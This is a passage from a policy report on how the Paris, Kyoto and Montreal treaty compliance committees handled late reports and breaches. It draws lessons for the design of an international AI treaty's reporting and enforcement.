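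If a case remains unresolved, the committee can hold a dialogue with the Party, put it in touch with bodies that provide money and expertise, make recommendations, or suggest an action plan and help to write it. The most severe measure is to issue findings of fact, a formal statement that the Party has not done what the treaty requires. By July 2026, 15 months after the first letters, a few members had volunteered to study how the committee might use these measures. The committee had also just reviewed the final draft of a guide to the help available for writing plans and reports, though governments that were late with theirs could probably have used the guide a year earlier.

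### The record in 2025 and 2026

The table shows how many Parties had submitted a new plan at each count. The figures up to July 2026 come from the committee's reports, except for the first row, which is derived from the 33 plans that UNFCCC's *PAICC 15 Meeting Report* (2025) counted between July and October 2025. The total falls from 195 Parties to 194 because the United States, which had already submitted a plan, left the agreement in January 2026.

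| Date | With a new plan | Without one | Plans since the previous count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2025 | 32 | 163 | – |
| 2 October 2025 | 65 | 130 | 33 |
| 27 March 2026 | 139 | 55 | 75 |
| 10 July 2026 | 149 | 45 | 10 |
| 9 November 2026 | 163 | 31 | 14 |
| 18 November 2026 | 167 | 27 | 4 |

The November figures are less official because they come from drafts of a closing text for COP31, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026) of 16 November and its redraft three days later. The Parties never adopted that text. The EU, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected it in the final hours, as Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) recounts.

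In July 2026 the committee found that all 194 Parties had a plan in force. Parties without a new plan still had one from an earlier round, and most of those run to 2030. By July, 105 of the 119 Parties that must file transparency reports had done so, according to UNFCCC's *Report on the 17th meeting* (2026). Peer discussions were far behind, as 49 Parties had taken part and another 37 had a place in November, leaving 108 still waiting after that. A queue this long is better evidence of the treaty's limited capacity than of Parties' reluctance.

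Secondary accounts of these cases need some care. C2ES says 208 Parties were in breach, which is more than the treaty has. The figure makes sense as a count of cases, because a Party that misses both its plan and its report has two. The committee had closed 50 cases in 2025, 88 in March 2026 and 11 in July, not counting one brief case about an expired plan. Another 45 plans and 14 reports were still missing, which brings the total to 208.

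### The dispute over naming

As of March 2026, 28 Parties had given the committee no information about their cases despite several reminders. The committee decided to write to each of them individually. According to UNFCCC's *Report on the 16th meeting* (2026), the committee also discussed naming, in its next report, any Party that still had not filed or replied. Members disagreed and postponed the question.

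By July the number of silent Parties had fallen to 12. Members disagreed again. They invited the 12 to a consultation in September and agreed to discuss then whether to name them in the committee's annual report, depending on how the Parties responded. UNFCCC's *Provisional Agenda and Annotations* (2026) lists the annual report as an item for 1–4 September. It is unclear whether the committee named anyone.

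The committee discusses individual cases behind closed doors and has not explained the split. Members in favour of naming could argue that publicity is the only pressure left on a government that ignores every letter, that a plain statement of fact isn't a penalty, and that the rules already allow findings of fact. Members against it could answer that a ministry may be silent because it has lost its staff or is in the middle of a war, and that a public list would feel like punishment to the government concerned. The rules permit a decision by three quarters of the members present if they cannot reach consensus, but the committee chose to wait both times.

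Anyone can already work out from the public registry which countries have no new plan, so naming them would newly reveal only which ones have also ignored the committee. A treaty could avoid the dispute over naming by requiring the secretariat to publish, after every deadline, a table of what each Party has filed and whether it has answered the committee's letters. Nobody would then have to decide to single out a government.

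### Did the letters bring in the plans?

Between July 2025 and November 2026, the number of missing plans fell from 163 to 27. The secretariat's legal director, Christine Adam, told committee members in March 2026 that their efforts had helped build momentum and had driven the closure of the 50 cases resolved in 2025. Her division supports the committee, so she knows the cases well but is not a neutral judge.

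Much of the rise would probably have happened anyway. In February 2025, two months before the committee opened its cases, an EU spokeswoman told reporters that the bloc would present its target "well ahead" of COP30, the summit in Brazil that November. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that analysts already expected China's plan in the second half of the year. The EU submitted its plan in early November for itself and its 27 member states, which accounts for 28 of the 75 plans that arrived between October 2025 and March 2026. That submission depended on a long fight among European governments over the target.

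The timing of the other plans also suggests that summits mattered. Parties had another deadline at the end of September 2025, when the UN stopped accepting plans for its yearly assessment. Dawn's *World far off track to meet climate goals, says UN* (2025) reported that 64 Parties had met it. By late March 2026, the total had risen by 75 to 139. The UN Development Programme's *NDC Insights Series* counts 128 Parties that submitted plans in 2025, so at least 64 of those 75 plans must have arrived in the last three months of that year, around the time of COP30. After COP30, the pace dropped to about three plans a month, although the committee was still writing letters. It rose again in November 2026, when four plans arrived in the nine days after COP31 opened.

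Practical help was another influence. UN teams helped 61 countries prepare their plans, far more than the handful that consulted the committee. The head of the UNFCCC secretariat also sent a reminder, *Message to Parties to the Paris Agreement*, on 1 June 2026. Three plans had arrived between late March and that date, and seven more arrived in the next six weeks. But the committee's individual letters had asked for answers before the July meeting, so the effects of the reminder and the letters are hard to separate.

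Comparisons with other rounds of pledges give a rough idea of what might have happened without the letters. The previous round of climate plans was due in February 2020, when the committee was not yet running cases of this kind. About 150 countries had submitted new or updated plans 21 months later, by the end of the Glasgow summit, compared with 167 at the same point in the current round. The pandemic delayed the earlier round, which could explain the whole difference. Only 58 per cent of countries had submitted biodiversity pledges two years after the deadline, according to Dunne (2026), in *COP17*, compared with 86 per cent for current climate plans after 21 months. The biodiversity convention has no compliance committee, but it also gets far less attention from heads of government.

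The letters seem to have been better at getting replies. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the committee heard from one Party about a missing plan and from two about missing reports. After it wrote individually to the Parties that had not replied and raised the possibility of naming them, it heard from 16 about plans and three about reports. No summit took place in those months to explain the increase. The committee therefore probably persuaded governments to explain themselves and may have sped up some of the last plans, but the evidence does not show that it produced most of the plans.

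The plans themselves have changed little. Climate Action Tracker, a research group that rates governments' pledges, estimates that the world would warm by 2.6°C by 2100 if every government met its targets for 2030 and 2035. Its estimate was the same a year earlier, and its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) concludes that the new round of plans did not meaningfully improve the outlook. As with the whaling quotas, better compliance did not bring the Parties much closer to the treaty's goal.

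### What an AI treaty could take from Paris

An AI treaty would gain most from the automatic trigger. Suppose each Party must submit a list of AI incidents every six months. The day after the deadline, the secretariat would know which lists were missing, and the committee would have to ask why. Neither China nor the United States would need to accuse the other. The procedure is cheap and needs no access to a data centre. It would also give a willing but inexperienced regulator someone to ask for help.

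That help is less useful when the late Party is rich. The Paris committee deals with many governments that struggle to find the staff for a national plan, but frontier AI developers are concentrated in a few countries whose ministries can easily produce a report. If one of those countries sent nothing, the choice would probably be deliberate, and another letter might make little difference. Delay also matters more for AI. Twelve Parties had still not answered the Paris committee 15 months after it opened its first cases, and a leading AI company can release several new models in that time. A Party can also leave the treaty, as the United States did, and the committee can then no longer follow up with it.

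The rule on content would cause most of the difficulty. Under the Paris rules, a government could submit an empty incident list, and the committee would have to close the case even if newspapers had reported several incidents. If the regulator's log contradicted the company's system card, the committee would need the government's permission to ask about the discrepancy.

Drafters could relax both rules without adding any penalty. They could let the committee check that each report contains every item the treaty lists, such as the auditor's account of what it was able to examine, and let it ask about contradictions without the Party's consent. Governments might resist even this, since many firmly oppose having their climate plans compared. A Party's report could also be complete and consistent even if its regulator receives every safety test on time but doesn't understand any of them.

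## Penalise a breach: the Kyoto Protocol's enforcement branch

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits on the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries for the years 2008 to 2012. Its compliance committee had a facilitative branch to help Parties and an enforcement branch to penalise them. During those years the enforcement branch suspended six countries from the protocol's carbon markets, none of them for excessive emissions. Five of the six cases were about whether the government was competent to measure its emissions, which is similar to asking whether a government is competent to supervise its AI companies.

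### Two branches and the expert reviewers

Each branch had ten members: one from each of the UN's five regional groups, one from the small island states, two from industrialised countries and two from other countries. They served as individuals, and those in the enforcement branch needed legal experience. UNFCCC's *Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* (2001) contains the rules, which the Parties formally adopted in 2005. Members had to seek consensus, but if they couldn't reach it, they could decide by a three-quarters majority. In the enforcement branch, that majority also had to include most of the voting members from industrialised countries and most of those from other countries, so neither group could find a Party in breach without support from the other.

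The enforcement branch needed eight of its ten members present, but it fell short at four of its six meetings between November 2011 and October 2012 and had to collect the missing votes electronically. Some members had withdrawn at short notice. The committee also complained in the UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties* (2012) that the climate secretariat did not pay every member's travel costs.

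A Party could open a case about itself or, with supporting information, about another Party. Campaign groups could send facts to a branch but not start a case. In practice, the enforcement cases came from teams of expert reviewers, who examined each industrialised country's reports and sometimes visited the country. If they found that a government had broken a mandatory rule and not fixed the problem, they recorded a "question of implementation" in their report, and the secretariat had to pass it to the committee.

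This gave the reviewers a lot of power. The legal scholar Zahar points out that they had broad discretion over which problems to report. The committee was concerned that different teams might apply different standards and that there were too few experts, according to UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties* (2008). Reviews could also be slow. The report on Canada's first submission took almost 13 months, although the deadline was a year.

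### From question to final decision

The enforcement branch had an ordinary procedure and a faster one for cases that affected a country's access to the carbon markets.

| Step | Ordinary deadline | Fast-track deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary examination of whether the question is well founded, more than trivial and based on the treaty | 3 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Written submission by the Party | 10 weeks from notice of the case | 4 weeks from notice |
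| Hearing, if the Party wants one | 4 weeks after its request or submission, whichever is later | 2 weeks after its request or submission, whichever is later |
| Preliminary finding, or a decision to drop the case | 4 weeks after the hearing | 2 weeks after the hearing, and at most 6 weeks from notice |
| Reply by the Party | 10 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Final decision | 4 weeks | 2 weeks |

An ordinary case could last 35 weeks and a fast-track case 14 if the Party used all its time, or longer if the branch extended the deadlines. Hearings were normally public, but the Party had to leave before the members deliberated. If the Party did not reply to the preliminary finding, the branch made the finding final.

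A suspended Party could ask for reinstatement at any time, through a review team or directly. Climate Action Network (2021), a coalition of campaign groups, says the Umbrella Group, a negotiating bloc that included Canada, Japan and Russia, fought hard for this procedure. The coalition took this as a sign that these countries expected the penalties to bind them.

Appeals were much more limited. A Party could appeal to the Meeting of the Parties only against a decision about its emissions limit and only on the ground that it had been denied due process. It had to appeal within 45 days, and the decision stood while the appeal was pending. Three quarters of the Parties voting could override the decision, but they then had to send the case back to the branch.

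### The consequences and the 1.3 rule

When a Party broke the rules on measuring and reporting emissions, the branch declared it in non-compliance and required a plan within three months. The plan had to analyse the causes, list remedies and set a timetable of no more than a year. If the breach also made the Party ineligible for the carbon markets, the branch suspended it from all three. These were the trade in emission allowances between governments and two schemes for earning credits from projects in other countries.

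A Party that exceeded its emissions limit faced a harsher set of consequences. After the final expert review, it had 100 days to buy allowances to cover the excess. If it was still over the limit, it had to write a plan for meeting its next limit, and it lost the right to sell allowances. For every tonne of excess, the branch would also deduct 1.3 tonnes from the Party's allowance for the next period.

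Suppose a country may emit 500 million tonnes over five years and emits 520 million. It buys allowances for 5 million tonnes during the 100 days, which leaves an excess of 15 million. The branch deducts 1.3 × 15 = 19.5 million tonnes from the country's next allowance, so an allowance of 480 million tonnes would fall to 460.5 million. The country has in effect borrowed 15 million tonnes and must return 19.5 million, which over five years is equivalent to interest of about 5.4 per cent a year.

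This penalty is weak because governments negotiate their own limits for each period. A country that expects to lose 19.5 million tonnes can hold out for an allowance of 499.5 million, which leaves it with the 480 million it would have had anyway. If it accepts no new limit, the branch has nothing to deduct from. This could realistically have happened, since Japan and Russia took no limits for the second period, from 2013 to 2020. The amendment that set limits for the other countries entered into force only on 31 December 2020, the last day of that period.

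### Greece, 2008: a fault in the supervision

By the start of 2007, every industrialised Party had to have a "national system" for estimating its emissions. UNFCCC (2005) defines this as all the institutional, legal and procedural arrangements a country makes for that purpose. The government had to put one body in overall charge, divide the tasks among agencies, and ensure that they had competent staff and could finish on time. It also needed a plan for checking the quality of the work and an archive of the data and methods behind each figure.

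When reviewers examined Greece's system in 2007, the technical work had just moved from an outside contractor to the environment ministry. The reviewers could not establish who was now responsible for what, had no information on how the contractor had passed on its knowledge, and could not meet the new staff. Greece's emissions inventory for 2005, due in April 2007, did not arrive until late November. By the start of 2008 the ministry had handed part of the work to another contractor, which raised the same concerns.

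The secretariat received the reviewers' report on 28 December 2007, and on 22 January 2008 the branch voted unanimously to open a fast-track case. It invited four experts to advise it, two of them from the team that had reviewed Greece, and held a hearing in Bonn on 4 and 5 March. The Greek delegation described a new system with clearer responsibilities and more capacity. The members acknowledged the progress but still doubted the staff's competence, their ability to finish on time, and the system's ability to survive another change of contractor. On 6 March they issued a preliminary finding of non-compliance.

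Greece sent further information on 8 April, a week before its next inventory was due. The branch replied that filing this inventory on time would not by itself prove the system was sound. It confirmed its finding on 17 April by eight votes to one, 15 weeks after the committee had received the case. Greece lost access to the carbon markets and had three months to produce a plan. The branch also said it could not judge the new system until reviewers had visited again and examined an inventory the system had produced.

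Greece submitted its plan on 16 July. On 7 October the branch found the plan inadequate because it did not give enough information on the required points, and asked for a revised version. The Climate Litigation Database's *Non-compliance Procedure of Greece Under The Kyoto Protocol* records that the branch restored Greece's eligibility on 13 November 2008, nearly seven months after suspending it.

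The decision is the closest precedent for judging how well a state supervises AI developers, because it did not rest on any error in Greece's emissions figures. If a government moved its safety testing from a public institute to a contractor, a committee could ask who now approves the tests and how the institute passed on its methods. It could also ask to interview the new testers and see the complete file of a test they had run.

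The precedent is less helpful on technical standards. The reviewers in Greece could rely on agreed international manuals for estimating emissions. AI testing has no equally settled manual, so reviewers might agree that a regulator was well organised but disagree about whether its tests were good.

### Croatia's dispute over its baseline

The dispute over Croatia was about how much it could emit; IISD (2009) reported that reviewers had few complaints about its national system. Croatia's limit was 5 per cent below its 1990 emissions, which were 31.7 million tonnes according to its inventory. But in 1990 Croatia was part of Yugoslavia and got much of its electricity from power stations in other republics. In 2006 the parties to the UN climate convention, the protocol's parent treaty, allowed it to add 3.5 million tonnes to its baseline. This would have let it emit about 16.6 million tonnes more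 over five years.

The reviewers refused to count the addition. On 26 November 2009 the enforcement branch agreed, finding that nothing in the protocol or in decisions made under it allowed the addition, and suspended Croatia from the carbon markets. In UNFCCC's *Appeal by Croatia against a final decision of the enforcement branch* (2010), the government argued that the branch should have read the convention and the protocol together. It also complained of unequal treatment, because Bulgaria, Hungary, Poland, Romania, Slovenia and Iceland had all received concessions under the convention that carried over to the protocol without further approval. The branch had already said that it had no mandate to ensure equal treatment and that Croatia should take the matter to the Meeting of the Parties.

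The Meeting of the Parties considered Croatia's appeal in Cancún in late 2010 but did not finish, and postponed it for a year. Croatia had meanwhile declined to submit the plan that the branch required, and the suspension continued (UNFCCC, 2012). Croatia withdrew its appeal in August 2011 and accepted the reviewers' figure in December. UNFCCC's *Decision under paragraph 2 of section X* (2012) restored its eligibility on 8 February 2012, more than two years after the suspension began.

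Greece regained its eligibility by improving its work, while Croatia had to give up a legal position it had good reasons to hold. Similar disputes are likely under an AI treaty, such as whether a military laboratory counts as a frontier developer. An enforcement body can apply a clear rule, but when the rule is ambiguous, the losing side may reasonably feel the penalty is unfair. Drafters could require the Meeting of the Parties to decide such questions by a fixed date, with the penalty suspended if it misses that date.

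### The other cases

The table covers the remaining enforcement cases up to October 2012, except one about Canada. Each duration runs from the final decision to reinstatement.

| Party | Issue | Length of suspension | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria | National system | 7 months (June 2010 to February 2011) | Reinstated |
| Romania | National system | 10½ months (August 2011 to July 2012) | Reinstated after its third progress report |
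| Ukraine | National system | 5 months (October 2011 to March 2012) | Reinstated; the branch had postponed its decision once |
| Lithuania | National system | 10 months (December 2011 to October 2012) | Reinstated after one refusal and a new expert review |
| Slovakia | National system; estimates for road transport and some industrial gases | None | Breach declared in August 2012; plan accepted in October |

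UNFCCC's *Questions of Implementation* also lists later cases about Ukraine, Monaco, Kazakhstan and Liechtenstein. Zahar concludes that most of the branch's cases involved institutional design problems that the countries soon fixed.

The branch judged the reviewers' conclusions for itself. In Slovakia's case, it accepted their corrected estimates for industrial gases but rejected those for road transport. It also decided that Slovakia's national system was partly impaired, but not badly enough to justify a suspension. In Lithuania's case, it refused the government's first request for reinstatement in July 2012 and waited for reviewers to examine the country's system again before lifting the suspension.

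### South Africa's complaint and the facilitative branch

The facilitative branch had a much less productive start. In May 2006 South Africa, writing as chair of the G77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, complained that 15 industrialised countries had not submitted progress reports due in January. Members disagreed about whether a letter sent on behalf of a bloc counted as a submission by a Party. For most of the 15 countries, the branch could not reach a three-quarters majority either to proceed or to drop the matter, so it never asked these governments why their reports were late.

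The branch's special tasks were also narrow, and some expired when the first period began in 2008. According to UNFCCC's *Experience of the facilitative branch of the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee* (2017), the committee asked the Meeting of the Parties in 2007 and 2009 what it could do about late national reports. Both times the Parties expressed concern or urged governments to file, but did not answer. Luxembourg's report was nearly three years late by October 2008. In 2010 the branch stopped waiting for guidance and took up a late report from Monaco without a formal case. The Paris Agreement's automatic trigger later avoided this problem.

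The two branches differed in large part because cases reached them differently. South Africa's complaint set one bloc of states against another, and members had to vote on whether to hear it. A report from an expert team concerned one country and one technical fault, and the enforcement branch usually took it up by consensus.

### Canada's exit

Canada appeared before both branches. In April 2008 reviewers reported that it had not set up a working national registry, the electronic system that records a country's emission allowances. Canada blamed slow procurement, which it had begun only in July 2007. An independent assessment published on 12 June, two days before the hearing, found the registry largely ready, and the enforcement branch closed the case on 15 June.

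The decision nevertheless recorded that Canada had been in non-compliance when the reviewers' report came out. Canada asked the branch to delete this sentence, arguing that the rules allowed the branch to decide only whether a Party "is" in compliance, not whether it "was". The branch did not change the decision, and Canada's protest appeared as an annex to the committee's annual report. The dispute suggests that governments care about the wording of findings even when, as in this case, they face no penalty.

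Canada's emissions limit was a far bigger problem. The country had promised to reduce its emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level, but official projections put them at 21 per cent above it. On 15 December 2011 Canada gave notice that it would leave the protocol a year later. The facilitative branch wrote on 9 February 2012 to offer a dialogue and advice, its first early warning to any country. Canada replied in April that there was "little value" in further engagement, because it would no longer be a Party when the committee assessed compliance. The branch published the letters and closed the matter in October.

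This could suggest that the penalties drove Canada out. At the 1.3 rate, its projected excess would have reduced its emissions allowance by about 35 per cent of its 1990 emissions for each year of a second period of the same length. The timing also fits, because the withdrawal took effect 16 days before the first period ended. Canada's letter to the branch shows that its officials understood what the timing meant for the assessment.

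The formal penalties would probably have had little effect on Canada. It had already said that it would not accept a limit for the second period, so the branch would have had nothing to deduct from. It also had no surplus allowances to sell, so losing the right to sell them would not have mattered. When the environment minister, Peter Kent, announced the withdrawal, he objected that the protocol did not limit the emissions of the United States or China. He also said that staying in would cost about C$14 billion, but this was roughly the price of the foreign credits Canada would have needed to comply.

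The high cost of compliance and the lack of limits on competitors therefore explain Canada's decision to leave better than the penalties do. The prospect of an official finding of breach probably affected the timing. Canada might have left just as readily if the committee had been able to publish findings but not impose penalties.

The withdrawal also exposed a gap in the treaty. UNFCCC's *Canada’s withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol and its effects* (2014) finds that the protocol does not clearly establish whether Canada still had to report certain information about the years when it was a Party. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea explicitly preserves obligations that arose before a state left. An AI treaty could likewise require a departing Party to account for training runs and incidents up to its last day as a Party, and allow the committee to finish any open case.

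### Why the suspensions worked

All six suspended countries eventually accepted the branch's conclusions, five of them within a year. Clear duties helped, because a reviewer could check whether a country had put one body in charge, trained its staff and archived its data, and a government that failed could see what it had to do. Only Croatia's suspension, which involved a dispute over what the rules meant, lasted more than a year.

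The branch also depended on reviewers who could visit a country, question its officials and open a case without any government's approval. Reviewers for an AI treaty would be harder to recruit because many people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. Governments might also refuse to let foreign specialists read their regulators' files. Climate reviewers mostly dealt with statistics about fuel, farms and factories, which are rarely as sensitive as the results of a test for dangerous AI capabilities.

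The threat of losing market access mattered because some countries had many allowances to sell. Emissions in Ukraine, Romania, Bulgaria and Lithuania had collapsed along with heavy industry after 1990, which left these countries with large surpluses. Ukraine asked for reinstatement less than seven weeks after submitting its plan. The European Union was another source of pressure. Greece, Bulgaria, Romania and Lithuania were members and had to follow its rules on emissions reporting, and Croatia was negotiating to join. Ukraine was outside the EU and had the shortest suspension, which supports the idea that the markets mattered, though one case is weak evidence.

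An AI treaty would have to create a benefit that could be suspended in the same way. Mutual recognition of safety approvals, as in civil aviation, would be a better choice than sharing incident reports, because losing access to the reports would leave a country with a weak regulator even less able to prevent accidents. A country whose regulator failed a review could lose recognition of its approvals until reviewers confirmed that the problems were fixed, and its developers would meanwhile have to repeat their tests abroad.

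How a great power would respond to such a penalty is unknown. None of the six suspended countries was a great power, and the United States never ratified the protocol.

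## Combine help with pressure: the ozone and wildlife trade treaties

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has one committee that can recommend either help or penalties. For more than thirty years it dealt with breaches almost entirely through advice, money and warnings. CITES, the 1973 treaty on trade in endangered species, uses a similar mixture but suspends trade far more readily. Both treaties rely heavily on governments' own reports, which can miss breaches. In the 2010s, scientists measuring the atmosphere found thousands of tonnes of a banned gas that no government had reported under the Montreal Protocol.

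### The Implementation Committee

The Meeting of the Parties elects ten Parties to the Montreal Protocol's Implementation Committee for two years, with a balance between regions. Its members are governments, whereas members of the Paris and Kyoto committees serve as individuals. A government involved in a case may not help write or adopt the recommendations on it.

The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex IV* sets out three ways to start a case. A Party that doubts another's conduct can write to the secretariat with supporting information, and the other Party normally has three months to reply. The secretariat can raise a possible breach it notices in the Parties' data. A Party can also report itself if it cannot comply despite its "best, bona fide efforts". Members of the public cannot open a case, but the committee may consider other information the secretariat receives and passes on.

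The committee makes recommendations, and the Meeting of the Parties decides. Werksman (1996), in *Compliance and Transition*, reproduces the list of measures the Parties can choose from:

- Item A is assistance, including money, technology, training and help with collecting data.
- Item B is a caution.
- Item C is the suspension of specific rights and privileges under the treaty, such as trade or access to funding.

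Most cases are small. The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026) describes several from the committee's July meeting. Zambia appeared to have used too much of a group of refrigerants called hydrofluorocarbons because its officials had counted mixtures and their ingredients separately. They corrected the figures against customs records, and the committee closed the case. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had used almost twice its allowance in 2024 and proposed to return to compliance by 2035. The Parties refused to accept such a long delay, and the government submitted a plan to comply by 2027. Israel had reported its own breach, which it attributed to wartime needs, and its use was back within the limit a year later.

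The Ozone Secretariat's numbered list of the committee's recommendations had reached 1,070 by 2025. Reporting has improved since the early 1990s, when only about half of the Parties fully met the requirement. By July 2026, all 198 Parties except Armenia had reported their data for 2024.

### Money and trade behind the recommendations

Much of the committee's influence comes from the Multilateral Fund, a separate body that the Parties created in 1990 to pay developing countries' extra costs of complying. The Fund's staff attend the committee's meetings, as do the UN agencies and the World Bank, which carry out the Fund's projects. So people who know a country's factories and unfinished projects are present when its government says it cannot meet a target.

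The Parties have also linked this help to performance. In difficult cases, their decisions usually state that a country will count as a Party "in good standing", and remain eligible for assistance, while it keeps to an agreed plan, and warn that the Parties will consider suspending its rights if it does not. A government can therefore lose its good standing and its eligibility for assistance without a formal penalty.

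The ozone treaty bans members from trading controlled chemicals with countries outside it, so a government that leaves loses suppliers and customers. The Parties can also apply this ban to a member by treating it as an outsider for the chemical concerned.

This influence depends on donors continuing to pay. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported an expert estimate that developing countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion from the Fund for 2027 to 2029. In November 2026 the Parties agreed on $695 million, including $335 million left over from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The previous three-year budget was almost $1 billion. If projects run short of money, governments will find it easier to blame donors for missed targets, and the committee will have less to offer them.

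### Russia's late phase-out

Russia was the first large test of this approach. In 1992 it produced an estimated 74,513 tonnes of the main ozone-depleting chemicals, about 10 per cent of the world total, according to the World Bank's *Implementation Completion Report* (2004). Tonnes under the treaty are weighted by how much each chemical damages ozone. Russia also supplied many of its neighbours. As an industrialised country, it had to end almost all production and use of these chemicals by 1 January 1996.

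In October 1994 Russia warned the other Parties that it might miss the deadline. In May 1995 it made a similar statement jointly with Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine. None of the five had called the statement a self-report, but the committee treated it as one. Russia accepted this and sent representatives to the committee's meetings.

Russia asked for up to five more years, no new limits on its trade, and financial help. It argued that the Soviet Union, not Russia, had joined the treaty, and that the Soviet collapse excused it because the collapse was beyond its control. The first argument was weak, since Russia had ratified the stricter targets in January 1992. Russia also admitted that it had met earlier targets because its economy had slumped, not because of its policies.

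The committee and the Russian delegation could not agree on monitoring and trade, so the committee sent its recommendations to the Meeting of the Parties in December 1995 without Russia's consent. Russia objected there too and demanded a vote. The secretariat replied that, by established practice, a decision still passed by consensus if only one Party objected, and the objection was recorded. Without that practice, Russia could have blocked the decision about itself.

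The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VII/18* allowed Russia to continue exporting the chemicals to industrialised members of the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, but required it to make sure that those countries did not resell them. The decision did not clearly state whether Russia could export to anyone else. Several developing countries wanted to shut Russia out of their markets, where their own producers competed with it, but they did not succeed. The Ozone Secretariat recorded in 1997 that Russia had stopped exports to other industrialised countries from July 1996 but still allowed them to developing ones.

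The conditions on money mattered more. Russia was officially too developed for the Multilateral Fund, so it turned to the Global Environment Facility, an international fund for environmental projects. The Facility would pay only with the committee's endorsement, and the 1995 decision made payments depend on Russia settling any questions with the committee. In 1996 the Facility's council asked for the committee's opinion before approving a second instalment. It then released the money on condition that Russia answered the committee's questions satisfactorily. This arrangement let the committee hold up part of a $60 million grant even though it had no money of its own.

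Russia nevertheless used 13,955 tonnes in 1996, and the Parties recorded the breach in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VIII/25*. Its use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the most important group, had fallen by about 40 per cent in a year, but its factories kept making them. As long as CFCs were cheap, companies that used them had little reason to switch. In October 1998 ten donor countries pledged $19 million to compensate the producers for closing, on top of $10 million from the Facility, according to edie's *Donors commit funds to close Russia’s CFC factories*. The following month, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision X/26*, the Parties held Russia to its promise to end production by 1 June 2000, supported further assistance while it made progress, and warned that failure could lead to trade measures.

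According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIII/17*, Russia missed its targets for 1999 and 2000. Annual CFC production doubled from 14,196 tonnes in 1998 to 28,975 in 2000, perhaps because the factories wanted to sell as much as possible before they closed. Production ended on 20 December 2000, and the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIV/35* accepted the 2001 data as confirmation of a complete phase-out.

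Russia had taken almost exactly the five extra years the Parties had refused it. The refusal was still useful, because Russia remained formally in breach throughout and had to keep explaining itself to the committee to get the money. The committee was only partly responsible for the result. Many Russian manufacturers had shut or shrunk for economic reasons, and the trade conditions left Russia its most promising markets. Paying the producers to close probably made the biggest difference, since it ended the supply and made a return to the old chemicals unlikely. The World Bank rated the project's outcome as satisfactory and the Russian government's performance as unsatisfactory.

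A similar arrangement could work for a state building its first AI regulator. A fund could pay for staff, training and testing equipment in instalments, releasing each one after the committee received satisfactory answers about the last. This arrangement would have little effect on the leading AI states, which can pay for their own regulators.

### North Korea: suspension without assistance

In North Korea's case, neither money nor trade was available to bring the country back into compliance. In 2020 North Korea was using and producing too many hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which had replaced CFCs in many products. The Parties accepted its plan to return to compliance by 2023 and offered assistance, but the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXII/6* made the plan subject to UN Security Council sanctions. Those sanctions stopped the projects meant to help.

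In 2021 North Korea exceeded its agreed HCFC limits by only 0.01 tonnes for production and 0.03 for consumption. In 2023 it reported producing 24.77 tonnes after promising to produce none, and it consumed 57.76 tonnes against a limit of 33.20. After years of unanswered requests, the Parties suspended all HCFC trade with North Korea in November 2025 through the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/12*, formally applying item C for the first time.

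North Korea called the suspension wholly unacceptable and said that its reductions had always depended on equipment and technology that never arrived. There was also little trade to cut off, because no Party had reported exporting HCFCs to North Korea since 2021. In July 2026 the committee was considering holding an online workshop and asking another country to help it contact North Korea.

The whole case rested on figures that North Korea had supplied itself. A government that wanted to avoid trouble could have reported smaller ones.

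### CFC-11: a breach that no report showed

Trade records provide some protection against false reports because the exporter and the importer both record a shipment. For 2024, governments named the destination of 99 per cent of reported exports and the source of 72 per cent of reported imports, so the secretariat can check many of the exporters' figures against the importers'. Trade records do not help when a company makes a chemical and uses it in the same country.

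CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers used to make insulating foam. The treaty required all countries to end production by 2010, apart from a few exempted uses, and governments had reported almost no production since 2006. Because the gas breaks down slowly and at a known rate, scientists can estimate each year's emissions from how fast its concentration falls. In May 2018, scientists announced that the fall had slowed by about half after 2012. They estimated that annual global emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter. Old foam and refrigeration equipment also leak CFC-11, but the scientists thought new, unreported production was the more likely cause.

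The New York Times and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then traced some of the emissions to a refrigerant plant in Shandong province, according to the trade magazine CHEManager. China found and closed some illegal factories but denied that it was the main source of the rise.

A year later, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) narrowed down the location in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*. Stations at Gosan in South Korea and on the Japanese island of Hateruma had recorded spikes in CFC-11 when polluted air passed over them, and the researchers used weather models to work out where that air had come from. Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* reports that the spikes grew after 2012, while stations outside Asia showed signs of falling emissions in their regions.

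Researchers estimated that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly from Shandong, Hebei and nearby provinces. Some of them wrote in Dialogue Earth that the region's emissions had more than doubled, and that this rise accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. They could not attribute the rest, partly because large areas of the world had no monitoring station close enough to detect such emissions.

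Measurements published in 2021 showed that annual global emissions had fallen rapidly, by about 18,000 tonnes to roughly 52,000 tonnes in 2019, and that those from eastern China were back to about their level before the rise. The timing suggests that exposure and the Chinese crackdown worked, although nobody outside China can say how much each contributed. Some of the illegal gas may have remained in stockpiles and foam, as the Environmental Investigation Agency warned in 2019. If so, it would leak out over many years.

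The Implementation Committee had a small part in this. China's reports showed no breach for it to examine, and no government is known to have filed a formal complaint. The committee can gather information inside a country only at that country's invitation, and a secretariat official said in 2026 that, as far as he knew, it had never done so. The Meeting of the Parties discussed the emissions directly and asked for more research and information, but it never declared China in non-compliance.

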